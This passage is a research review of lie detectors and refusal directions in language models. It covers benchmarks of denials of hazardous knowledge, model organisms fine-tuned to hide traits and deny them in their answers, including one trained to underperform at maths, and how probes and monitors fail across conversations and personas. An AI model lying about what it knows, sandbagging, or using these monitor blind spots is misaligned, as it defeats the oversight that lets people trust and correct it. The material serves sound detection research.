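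The evidence that different kinds of lie share something is strongest for plain falsehoods. A probe trained only on definitions works on ethics, and one trained on facts with confounders removed detects the false claims of a medieval physician. Algebra doesn't explain either result. For sycophantic lies, the main evidence is that joint training succeeds when its data include them. Probes trained on four other types of truth reached only 0.62 on these lies in the chat version of the 70B model.

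More tests that leave out a whole kind of lie would help settle whether a detector generalizes to kinds it wasn't trained on. Researchers would train on every kind but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each kind. A general direction should work on the missing kind, while a sum of separate detectors should fail on it.

In the meantime, developers could run several specialised probes side by side, as both Natarajan and colleagues and Moustafa and colleagues suggest, but the false alarms would add up. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest replies and their errors are independent, at least one of them will flag about 15% of honest replies. Keeping the total at 1% would require each probe to flag only about 0.06%, and this stricter threshold would make each probe miss more lies. The combined false alarm rate is lower if the probes tend to make the same mistakes. Natarajan and colleagues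 did find that many of their probes gave similar scores, but probes that agree so closely also add less coverage.

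## Tests in which a lie and an honest answer use the same words

A confounder can help a probe only if it differs between lies and honest answers. Researchers can rule out wording as a confounder by comparing lies and honest answers that use the same sentence. "I do not know the answer" is a lie if the model knows the answer and honest if it doesn't, and a probe that detects only the words will give both the same score.

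Instruction pairs also use identical statements, but the instructions before them differ, so a probe can detect the instructions instead of the lie. In the tests below, the instructions are the same too, and whether a statement is labeled a lie depends on what the model knows or believes. Researchers then have to establish what the model knows or believes, which may be as hard as detecting the lie.

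### How Liars' Bench labels denials of knowledge

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest replies that four open-weight models wrote. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Geometry of Lies* that the benchmark labels a reply as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, meaning whatever the model consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. An ordinary mistake doesn't count as a lie, because the model also makes it without pressure.

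The hardest of the seven datasets contains denials of hazardous knowledge. Its questions come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. The model sees a question with four options and must say only whether it knows the answer. Nobody tells it to lie, but the dangerous subject gives it a reason to. A denial is a lie if the model has shown elsewhere that it knows the answer.

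Llama 3.3 70B's replies divide as follows:

| | Denies knowing | Other replies |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 125 | 14 |
| Honest answers | 135 | 1,865 |

A detector that flags every denial, without reading any activations, flags 90% of the lies and 7% of the honest answers, but more than half of the replies it flags are honest. Its AUROC is 0.916, because the AUROC of a yes-or-no detector is the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of honest answers it passes, or (0.899 + 0.933)/2.

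The score is high only because most of the honest answers are claims to know. Al Zami and colleagues therefore also tested detectors on only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, these were 78 lies and 112 honest denials, and a detector that relies only on wording scores 0.5 on them.

### Persona directions follow the wording

Al Zami and colleagues extended the persona directions of Mahadik and Skapars by adding four roles that deny knowledge they have, such as a "feigned novice", and six honest counterparts. At Llama's middle layer, the direction built from the old and new roles together scored 0.912 on the full dataset, slightly below the score from wording alone. A direction built from only the new roles flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but 0% of the honest claims to know, so it mostly detects denials.

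As a baseline, the researchers tested 1,000 random directions, and 2.5% of them scored above 0.926 on the full dataset. The activations for denials and for claims to know apparently differ so much that a random direction often separates them, though either group may get the higher scores.

This could also explain some of the reversed scores in transfer tests. A probe that Al Zami and colleagues trained on instruction pairs scored 0.109 on this dataset at layer 20 of Llama and 0.936 at layer 40. Moustafa and colleagues concluded from the reversal on Mistral's version that the model represents false denials of hazardous knowledge in the opposite direction from plain fabrications. But a probe that happens to give lower scores to the wording of a denial would produce the same reversal, however the model represents lying.

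The next table gives AUROCs on identically worded replies at each model's middle layer. The last column is the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceed.

| Model | Lies / honest denials | Best of three persona directions | Instruction-pair probe | Knowledge direction | Top of random range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 / 112 | 0.721 | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 494 / 729 | 0.784 | 0.766 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
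| Qwen2.5 72B | 435 / 128 | 0.550 | 0.543 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34 / 85 | 0.624 | 0.481 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

(For Qwen and Gemma, Al Zami and colleagues had to rebuild the comparison from the benchmark's raw files. Gemma's replies share only their opening sentence.)

The persona directions are within the random range on Llama and Qwen and at its edge on Gemma. On Mistral, Mahadik and Skapars's original direction exceeds the random range.

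The range of scores from random directions is surprisingly wide. If Llama's lies and honest denials differed only by chance, random directions would rarely score above 0.58. The two groups must therefore differ in ways that affect much of the activation. Since the reply and the instructions are the same, the difference must come from the questions or from the information the model has about them.

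### A direction for what the model knows

To isolate the model's knowledge, Al Zami and colleagues built what they call a knowledge direction. Claude Opus wrote 60 general questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can answer, about private or unrecorded details of real places. The researchers placed each question in the benchmark's own template and wrote the reply themselves, once as "I do not know the answer." and once in a slightly longer form. They averaged the activations over each reply and computed

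v ∝ (mean over answerable questions) − (mean over unanswerable questions)

Both means come from the same two replies, so their wording can't account for v. The method needs no examples of lies, but among denials, a high score should indicate that the model knows the answer it is denying.

The knowledge direction scores above the random range on Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The margin on Qwen is narrow, and the 95% confidence interval there (0.545 to 0.655) includes the top of the range. The direction does not score above the range on Gemma, but that test has only 34 lies, too few to be conclusive.

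The questions are the main remaining confound, because a classifier that reads only their text can tell the answerable ones from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time. With a new set of more closely matched questions, the classifier's accuracy fell to 86%, and the resulting direction was almost identical to the first, with a score of 0.796 on Llama. The result is therefore less likely to depend on quirks of the first 120 questions. But the benchmark's lies and honest denials also answer different questions, and the ones whose answers a model knows may be easier or more common in its training text.

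The two kinds of ignorance also don't match exactly. In the benchmark, the model honestly denies knowing answers that exist, whereas the unanswerable questions used to build the direction have no recorded answer. The template is less of a concern for this test, because a direction built without it scored 0.794 on Llama and 0.837 on Mistral.

A cleaner experiment would train a model on the answers to a random half of a set of obscure questions. The two halves would then differ in topic and difficulty only by chance, so a direction that still separated lies from honest answers would be much better evidence that the activations encode the model's knowledge.

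Liars' Bench also includes models fine-tuned to know the user's gender and deny knowing it. On Llama, the knowledge direction separated these lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.861, above the random range, which reaches 0.824. When the researchers ran the same transcripts through the original Llama, the score fell to 0.629, which suggests that the signal comes mostly from the fine-tuned model's state rather than the text. On Mistral's version of the test, the direction scored only 0.440.

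The direction can fail badly outside denials because a model knows the answer both when it lies about it and when it replies honestly to a factual question. The direction scored 0.277 on lies that Gemma was instructed to tell.

None of these detectors would make a good monitor on its own. Al Zami and colleagues set a threshold for each dataset that flags 1% of its honest answers, then averaged the share of lies caught across each model's datasets. The best of six detectors caught 47% on Llama, 43% on Gemma, 23% on Mistral and 3% on Qwen. The knowledge direction caught 21% on Llama. Thresholds set on other data can catch even fewer lies. The instruction-pair probe scored 0.936 on Llama's hazardous-knowledge dataset, but it caught none of the 139 lies there when its threshold was set on ordinary conversations.

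### Model organisms with verified beliefs

The fine-tuned models that hide the user's gender are model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to have a known trait. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) question whether many such models lie at all. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green is lying if it still believes otherwise. But it may have come to believe the sentence, or it may produce it as a reflex.

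A survey of seven families of open-weight model organisms found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One earlier organism, trained to believe that its user was a woman, assumed the user was a man 23% of the time on new tasks. Asking a model whether it has hidden traits is not a reliable check, because Llama 3.3 70B, a common base for these organisms, reported hidden traits it had never been given on 17.5–20% of questions, compared with 0–2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

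Cooney and colleagues also use a stricter definition of lying, under which a model lies only if it knows, in the context where it makes a statement, that the statement is false. They read Liars' Bench as accepting a belief that the model shows in any context. The difference matters for the denials of hazardous knowledge, because a model might deny knowing an answer out of a habit learned in safety training, without retrieving the answer.

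Their own 13 organisms cover seven kinds of hidden behaviour and use two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Each organism acknowledges its behaviour in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and then denies it in the answer. One writes in its chain of thought that it knows the user is female, then answers that it has no information about the user's gender. The test set also includes control questions to which a similar denial is honest, such as whether the model knows the user's hair colour.

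Cooney and colleagues verified the beliefs in two ways. They discarded any reply whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the belief. This wasn't enough, because they had also trained the organisms on chains of thought, which the models might only be reciting. So they tested some of the organisms on new tasks where the belief matters but nobody asks about it. For example, a French translation of "I was very pleased" needs a feminine adjective if the speaker is a woman. The gender organisms acted on the trained belief in 60% of such tasks with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. Organisms trained to underperform at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions. (Even a model with a firm belief wouldn't reach 100%, since it can often give an acceptable answer without using the belief.)

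The researchers then compared how well detectors caught these trained lies with how well they caught lies that prompts had induced in the original models. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Input | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
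| Instruction-pair probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activation at the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | Yes/no probabilities on 50 follow-up questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe still ranks trained lies above honest answers fairly well, but the threshold set on ordinary conversations barely separates the two. Cooney and colleagues report an earlier problem with this probe's threshold. The code released by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set it on individual tokens instead of whole replies, and correcting this lowered the probe's recall on role-play from 96% to 73.2%.

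To test whether fine-tuning caused the drops, the researchers prompted the original model to hide the user's gender. The instruction-pair probe was at chance here too, so it fails on this style of lying even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. Other probes, trained on larger and more varied data, have since done better on the same organisms.

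A language model acting as a judge did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but its lead is partly an artefact of how the researchers selected the lies. The judge reads the chain of thought, and the researchers kept only lies whose chain of thought revealed what the model believed. On prompted lies from Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write a chain of thought before answering, the judge scored only 0.53.

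Cooney and colleagues see a circularity in any test of this kind. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already be able to detect the lie in some setting. Lies that no method can expose never enter the test set, so the results may overstate how well detectors would catch them.

### Whether a successful probe reads belief

Even with perfect labels, a successful probe might be detecting something other than belief. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) raised this objection to two early methods. Azaria and Mitchell had trained a classifier on statements labelled true or false, while Burns and colleagues had searched without labels for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores. According to Levinstein and Herrmann's summary of the paper, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, both methods failed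 to generalise "in very basic ways" on LLaMA 30b. They also argued that such methods were unlikely to succeed for conceptual reasons, even if language models have beliefs.

Many properties fit the same training data. A statement can be true, widely believed, or likely to appear in an encyclopaedia, and in most datasets these go together. A probe that detects whether most people believe a statement would match the labels as well as one that detects whether the model believes it. Searching without labels for a property that scores a statement and its negation oppositely doesn't help, because whether most people believe a statement also tends to fit that pattern.

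One reply is to build tests that separate these properties. von Klinski and colleagues did so for three of them. In addition to their test of compliance, they showed the model examples in which a scoring rule rewards mistakes, which made false answers more likely than true ones. They also gave the model a character with a false private belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", without telling the model to express it. All eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests, while their new probe passed all three. Comparing identically worded replies separates out wording in the same way. But such tests can't cover every alternative.

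Levinstein and Herrmann's follow-up, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), sets conditions beyond accuracy, including that the representation be coherent, work uniformly across subjects, and play a part in what the model does. Al Zami and colleagues have some early evidence on the last condition for their knowledge direction. When they subtracted it from the activations, the model denied being able to answer 70% of hazardous questions, up from 5%, although it still gave the answers when asked for them. Random directions of the same size raised denials by at most 10 percentage points. The model may therefore use something close to this direction when it reports what it knows. But adding the direction had no usable effect, there was no effect on general-knowledge questions, and Al Zami and colleagues call the results only suggestive.

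A more practical reply is that a monitor needn't detect belief to be useful. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will help auditors alongside other tools, from a strong hope, that lie detectors will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal" with 95% confidence. A probe that detects a correlate of lying may be enough for the weak hope. The objection applies fully to the strong hope, which Cooney and colleagues consider well out of reach for current methods.

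Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the usual arguments against language models having beliefs rest on a philosophical mistake, so their objection doesn't rule out better detectors.

### Geometry or labels

A linear boundary can separate false denials of knowledge from honest replies. Suppose one coordinate of an activation is 1 if the model knows the answer and −1 if it doesn't, and another is 1 if the reply denies knowledge and −1 if it claims knowledge. A false denial is at (1, 1), an honest claim at (1, −1) and an honest denial at (−1, 1). A linear probe with weights (1, 1) gives the false denial a score of 2 and both honest replies a score of 0, so a threshold of 1 separates them.

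A bluff, in which the model claims knowledge it lacks, is at (−1, −1) and gets the lowest score. False denials and bluffs together form the mismatch pattern described earlier, which no linear probe on these two coordinates can detect. Comparisons of identical denials contain no bluffs, so they can't show whether models also represent the mismatch linearly. Al Zami and colleagues also didn't compare linear and nonlinear probes on the identical replies, so their modest scores on those replies could reflect poorly chosen directions, nonlinear encoding or activations that carry little information about the lie.

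Wrong labels could also produce modest scores. Cooney and colleagues had a language model audit Llama's replies in another Liars' Bench dataset, in which models choose wrong answers to WMDP questions. The auditing model disagreed with the answer marked as correct for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect lie detector would flag 66% of the labelled lies and 13% of the labelled honest replies, and its AUROC would be only (0.66 + 0.87)/2 ≈ 0.77.

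Label errors of this size would be enough to explain why the linear probe that Moustafa and colleagues trained on Mistral's version of this dataset scored only 0.75 to 0.82. However, the audit covered a different model's replies, and the auditing model may have been wrong in some cases. The denials of hazardous knowledge draw on the same question bank and may have similar errors, but Cooney and colleagues did not check for them.

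Their organisms have better labels, but the results on them don't settle the question of geometry either. Cooney and colleagues considered both linear classifiers and small neural networks as probes, but they chose between them using prompted lies. They trained the Did-You-Lie probe separately on each organism, using lies about which country a city is in. Its decline therefore shows that a classifier for those lies transfers poorly to the hidden trait, which may still have a direction of its own. Fitting linear and nonlinear probes to half of each organism's denials, and testing them on questions about a different trait, would help distinguish these possibilities.

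## How directions change with conversation and instructions

Most of the transfer failures described so far came from moving a probe between datasets. A probe can also fail within one conversation, ranking the answers to a question correctly at the start and in reverse order a few turns later. Calibrating a monitor on short prompts therefore assumes that its direction keeps the same meaning as the conversation grows.

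### Facts that flip during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked directions for factuality and ethics through simulated conversations, mainly in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, balanced so that "yes" was right about half the time. They inserted each answer as the model's reply and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". A logistic regression learned to separate factual from non-factual answers on 90% of the questions, and they found the ethics direction in a similar way.

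They summarise the results with a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

where φ is the probe's score before the logistic function and the sum runs over the questions q. A negative margin means that, overall, wrong answers score higher than right ones.

The first test was a short exchange in which the user declares "opposite day" and the model gives two reversed answers, including that the Earth is much larger than the sun. Both the factuality and the ethics margins were negative by the end of the exchange. The probes had apparently learned to pick out the answer that fits the context, which in an empty prompt is the true or ethical one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the factuality probe's training data, to find a direction that ranks factual answers higher in both settings.

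They then tested this sturdier probe on two longer conversations. In one, taken from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had written neither, but the researchers replayed them as if it had. The margin for general questions stayed roughly where it was, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The model's own answers changed too, as its accuracy shows:

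| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The consciousness labels are debatable because they mark the model's denial of subjective experience as factual. The change was larger on the chakra questions, which are less ambiguous.

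The flip also appeared when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. It occurred at nearly every layer where the probe could read factuality (about layer 24 onwards). The flip was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of context. The opposite-day result also held in Qwen3 14B, but that model answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly in an empty prompt, so the longer tests had no reliable baseline.

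Framing strongly affected the margin. When the user asked for a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun and the model supplied one, the margin hardly moved. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious moved it somewhat more, but much less than the conversations did. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed.

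The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a different direction at the token before the answer, and adding it in an empty prompt pushed the model towards "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same intervention pushed the model towards "no" on chakra questions. Its effect on consciousness questions was similar before and after the conversation, so a successful test on one set of questions in a long context doesn't guarantee success on another. The experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the factuality direction, because the steering direction comes from a different token.

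A monitor's threshold can fail even while the monitor still ranks right answers above wrong ones. In the consciousness conversation, both right and wrong answers drifted towards the non-factual side. Suppose right answers start at 3 and wrong ones at −3, and the conversation lowers both by 4. Right answers now score −1 and wrong ones −7. The right answers still score 6 points higher, but a monitor that flags everything below 0 now flags them too.

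### A direction with two signs

A small example shows how a property can be perfectly linear in each of two contexts and invisible to any fixed direction. Let τ be 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let c be 1 in ordinary conversation and −1 in a role-play. Suppose that the activation has two coordinates, cτ and c:

| | Ordinary conversation | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
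| False answer | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |

The weights (1, 0) separate true from false answers perfectly in ordinary conversation, as do (−1, 0) in the role-play. With any fixed weights (w₁, w₂), the two true answers score w₁ + w₂ and −(w₁ + w₂), and the two false ones score w₁ − w₂ and −(w₁ − w₂). Both pairs are symmetric around zero, so if the four cases are equally common, the AUROC is 0.5 for any choice of weights.

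Multiplying the two coordinates gives c²τ = τ, so a quadratic probe can read the truth in both contexts. Two linear probes can do the same if another component first reads c and picks the right one. Because truth is linear within each context, though not across both, a developer who knows the contexts can keep using linear probes, one for each. Neither solution extends automatically to a third context, where the sign has to be learned again.

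Pooled test data can hide such a flip. If only 1% of conversations are role-plays, the weights (1, 0) give an overall AUROC of 0.99 even though they rank every true–false pair within the role-plays in the wrong order.

In the chakra conversation, c would have to vary from claim to claim, because claims about chakras flipped sign while general facts kept theirs. It would be 1 where the character's opinion matches the facts and −1 where it doesn't, which makes cτ just what the character would assert. Recovering the truth from cτ requires knowing which claims the character gets wrong, and a monitor can't determine that without some other information about the truth.

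The activation may contain that information. If a third coordinate were equal to τ, the fixed weights (0, 0, 1) would work everywhere, and the original probe would have learned the wrong direction. Opposite day seems to be such a case, since Lampinen and colleagues could add it to the training data. They used the longer conversations to choose a layer but did not train on them, so a fixed direction that works across those conversations may also exist.

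### What a deceptive instruction flips

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge statements "True" or "False" under three instructions: to be honest and answer correctly, to be dishonest and answer incorrectly, or just to answer. On plain affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct answer 97% of the time under the neutral instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 32% on negated statements and from 76% to 30% on a more varied set of claims. On statements joined by "or", it was close to guessing under either instruction. Mistral 7B still judged 92% of affirmative statements correctly when told to answer incorrectly, although Long and colleagues write that all their models readily follow deceptive instructions.

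They then trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to predict the answer the model had been told to give, with a separate probe for each instruction and layer. Accuracy on simple statements peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma. It was only slightly lower under the deceptive instruction. At layer 16 of Llama, for example, probes built with the method of Bürger and colleagues were 83% accurate under the honest instruction, 86% under the neutral one and 79% under the deceptive one.

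These probes can't show whether the activations follow the truth or the instructed answer. Under the deceptive instruction, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts one with weights w predicts the other equally well with weights −w. Long and colleagues argue that the factual signal survives, citing a single boundary in the middle layers that predicts the instructed answer under all three instructions. But they trained a separate boundary for each instruction, and a single boundary that predicted the instructed answer under all three would be following that answer rather than the truth. Applying the probe trained under the honest instruction, unchanged, under the deceptive one would help distinguish the two, but Long and colleagues don't report this test.

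Their other evidence comes from sparse autoencoder features, which they averaged over a whole dataset and compared between instructions. In Llama, the honest and neutral averages were nearly identical, with a cosine above 0.95, while the deceptive average moved away sharply between layers 10 and 16. This doesn't show that the truth direction reversed either. If true statements sit at μ + t and an equal number of false ones at μ − t, the average is μ, and it stays μ when the two groups swap places. The shift may only mean that the model represents the instruction to deceive.

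Much milder instructions also affect truth probes. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) compared truth directions fitted on bare statements with directions fitted on statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Ying and colleagues found that probes with perpendicular weights can still rank examples alike, so transfer is the better measure. Probes trained on bare statements transferred poorly to the question format at some layers for simple facts, and consistently so for statements that involve counting cities. Directions fitted under differently worded questions were closely aligned, which suggests that the change comes from asking for a judgement rather than from the exact wording of the question.

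Reference texts have a similar effect. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured the angle between a statement's truth vectors with and without a relevant passage, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis. A truth vector is the difference between the activations that precede a true and a false completion. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the angle began near 90 degrees, fell in the middle layers and never reached zero. An angle above zero is weak evidence of rotation, though, because the paper computed it separately for each statement, and noise alone can produce such an angle. If two vectors share a component of length 1 and each also has independent noise of length 1, the angle between them is about 60 degrees even though the underlying direction is the same. Passages that contradicted what the model learned in training produced larger angles than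 passages that agreed with it, which is stronger evidence.

### A change of truth or a change of character

The conversation results have two main interpretations. The model's representation of truth may have changed, so that by the end the model represents the claims about chakras as true. Or the direction may always have measured what the current character would assert. In a short prompt the character is a truthful assistant, so what it would assert and what is true are almost the same.

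Truth probes should respond to some context. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) give the example that describing a picture as four children playing in water should raise the probability that the children are wet. They found that relevant earlier sentences did change the output of truth probes in Llama 2 and OLMo models, but so did irrelevant ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) separates factual correctness from faithfulness to a supplied text, which allows following a false passage. A conversation that treats chakras as real might flip the output of a probe that mixes the two. The stories are evidence against this being the whole explanation, because they also supplied false premises but barely changed the margin.

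Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play reading. Their argument experiment supports it well, since a model more plausibly switches character with each message than keeps changing its mind. The reading is also supported by the finding that replayed conversations had about the same effect as ones the model took part in.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) provide more direct evidence in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five generic characters from similar eras. For each, they wrote false statements that the person would have believed (for Darwin, that a luminiferous aether transmits light) and others on the same topics that the person would have rejected. They scaled a truth probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

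Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers made the model identify as the character 98% of the time, but raised the probe's score for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When the researchers had the model assert one of these beliefs and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," it defended the claim only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for claims that were true and accepted in the character's era. It often retracted the claim while staying in character. With prompting alone, the probe's scores for the character's false beliefs were also close to its scores for falsehoods the character would have rejected.

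Other kinds of training went deeper. A longer procedure designed to instil a character raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended 62% of the character's false beliefs. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. There, false statements denying or excusing historical atrocities rose by 0.28. A model's representation of truth can apparently change, then, but in these experiments it took training to change it much. (The shift that Ying and colleagues found in how chat models represent sycophantic lies also came from training.)

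It is unclear why a prompt barely changed the probe's readings for Sturgeon and colleagues when a conversation reversed them for Lampinen and colleagues. The placement of the statements seems not to explain it. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly put them in the user's turn, where nobody expects them to match the character's opinions, but report that moving them to the model's turn made no significant difference. Another possible reason is that a prompt to play Darwin is openly a pretence, like the science-fiction stories, while the chakra conversation is never labelled as fiction.

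The two readings may both be partly right, since a model can represent a character's view and the truth at the same time. Schouten and colleagues describe work by Zhu and colleagues in which linear probes separately decoded what a story's main character believes and what is actually true. The new probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained could also tell whether replies given in character were true, though that result involved character prompts rather than long conversations that gradually drift.

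### What each reading means for a monitor

If the model's representation of truth has changed, a false claim about chakras is no longer strictly a lie, and a lie detector is right not to flag it. The claim may still harm the user, but detecting it would require checking an outside source of facts or asking the model the same question in a fresh conversation.

If the direction measures what the character would assert, the failure is worse, because a monitor calibrated on short prompts will miss lies the character would tell and flag true statements the character wouldn't make. The standard instruction-pair probe made a similar error when it flagged an honest answer from a Boeing spokesperson. A model trained to play a persona that denies a hidden goal could appear honest to the monitor for the same reason. This failure may be easier to fix, because the truth may still be represented along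 another direction.

The most useful experiment for telling these readings apart would be to train one linear probe on many drifting conversations, labelled by factual truth, and test it on held-out conversations. Success would show that a fixed direction for truth survives the drift. If the probe failed, researchers could fit a separate probe within each conversation to see whether truth was still readable there with a different sign. Each conversation would need far more than a handful of questions to keep these probes from just fitting noise.

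Researchers could also place the same claim in different speakers' turns at the same point in a conversation. A direction for truth should give the claim the same score each time, while the score from a direction for the character's assertions should change with the speaker. The paired falsehoods of Sturgeon and colleagues are similar in that both kinds are false and only the character's opinion differs. Under prompting, their probe scored the falsehoods the character believed relatively higher for all 15 characters, so the role had at least some effect on its scores.

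Another option is to end the role-play, though the result is harder to interpret. Lampinen and colleagues added a turn to the chakra conversation in which the user says the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin moved a long way back towards the correct answers but stayed below zero. Some of the change could be independent of the role, or the role could have persisted after one turn of criticism. The new turn also gives the model another role, that of a critic. The margin on general facts unexpectedly fell as well. Repeating the test with several ways of ending the role-play would show how much of the recovery depends on the role the model takes next.

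## Harmful requests and refusal

Harmful requests are easier to study than lies because labeling a request as harmful doesn't require knowing what the model believes, and refusals are visible in its output. But research on harmful requests often treats three properties as one: whether the request is harmful, whether the model represents it as harmful, and whether the model refuses it.

Whether a request is harmful, whether the model represents it as harmful, and whether the model refuses it are separate properties. A model may refuse a harmless question about how to "kill the lights" because of the word "kill". It may also answer a harmful request, whether or not it represents the request as harmful. Many datasets pair harmful requests that models refuse with harmless ones that they accept. The three properties then agree on every example, so a probe trained on such data could be detecting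 any of them.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones to separate harmfulness from refusal in the chat models Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole input, which includes fixed formatting tokens after the request. At each position, they separately averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, then checked which average the exceptions were closer to.

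At the end of the request, activations for accepted harmful requests were mostly closer to the harmful average, and those for refused harmless requests were mostly closer to the harmless average. At the end of the input, the pattern reversed, so the activations grouped by whether the model refused. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, so alarming words alone can't explain the grouping at the end of the request.

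The difference between the two averages gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between these directions was only about 0.1. This is weak evidence that the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, because the directions come from different tokens. Lie probes with nearly perpendicular weights can also rank examples similarly.

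A steering experiment is more convincing. Adding either direction could make Llama 3 refuse most harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues then appended a question asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests moved Qwen2's answers from "No" towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The two directions therefore have different effects, although the refusal direction may only promote negative words such as "No" and "Sorry".

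Zhao and colleagues also turned the harmfulness averages into a monitor, which they call Latent Guard. Its score is

Δ = average over layers of [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)]

where h is the activation at the end of the request and the two μ are the averages at that layer. The monitor flags a request if Δ is positive. At a single layer, the sign depends only on the dot product of h with μ_harmful/|μ_harmful| − μ_harmless/|μ_harmless|, so the boundary is flat. Averaging over layers adds only a rescaling by the length of each activation, which makes Latent Guard very nearly a linear monitor.

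The next table compares it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify requests. Each cell gives Latent Guard's result first.

| Model | Refused harmless requests passed | Accepted harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% / 84.4% | 93.9% / 45.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% / 50.0% | 59.3% / 37.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6% / 50.0% | 54.6% / 59.4% |

When Llama 2 accepts a harmful request, it usually still seems to represent the request as harmful. In the other two models, Latent Guard missed more than 40% of the accepted harmful requests. Those models may not represent the missed requests as harmful, or the direction may be poor because it came from averages over only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful requests barely changed the score, so this kind of monitor could keep working after a model stops refusing.

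### From one refusal direction to a cone

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates refusal. They subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones and found that changing activations along the resulting direction changed whether the model refused.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that many other directions also work. Instead of subtracting averages, they started from a random vector and adjusted it in small steps until it controlled refusal with little effect on answers to harmless requests. They then searched for whole regions of such vectors, in the shape of a cone:

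r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

where b₁ to b_N are perpendicular vectors of length 1. If b₁ is (1, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. A subspace would also contain the opposite vector (−1, 0), which should weaken refusal where (1, 0) strengthens it.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They checked each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random. In cones with more dimensions, more of these directions had little effect, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

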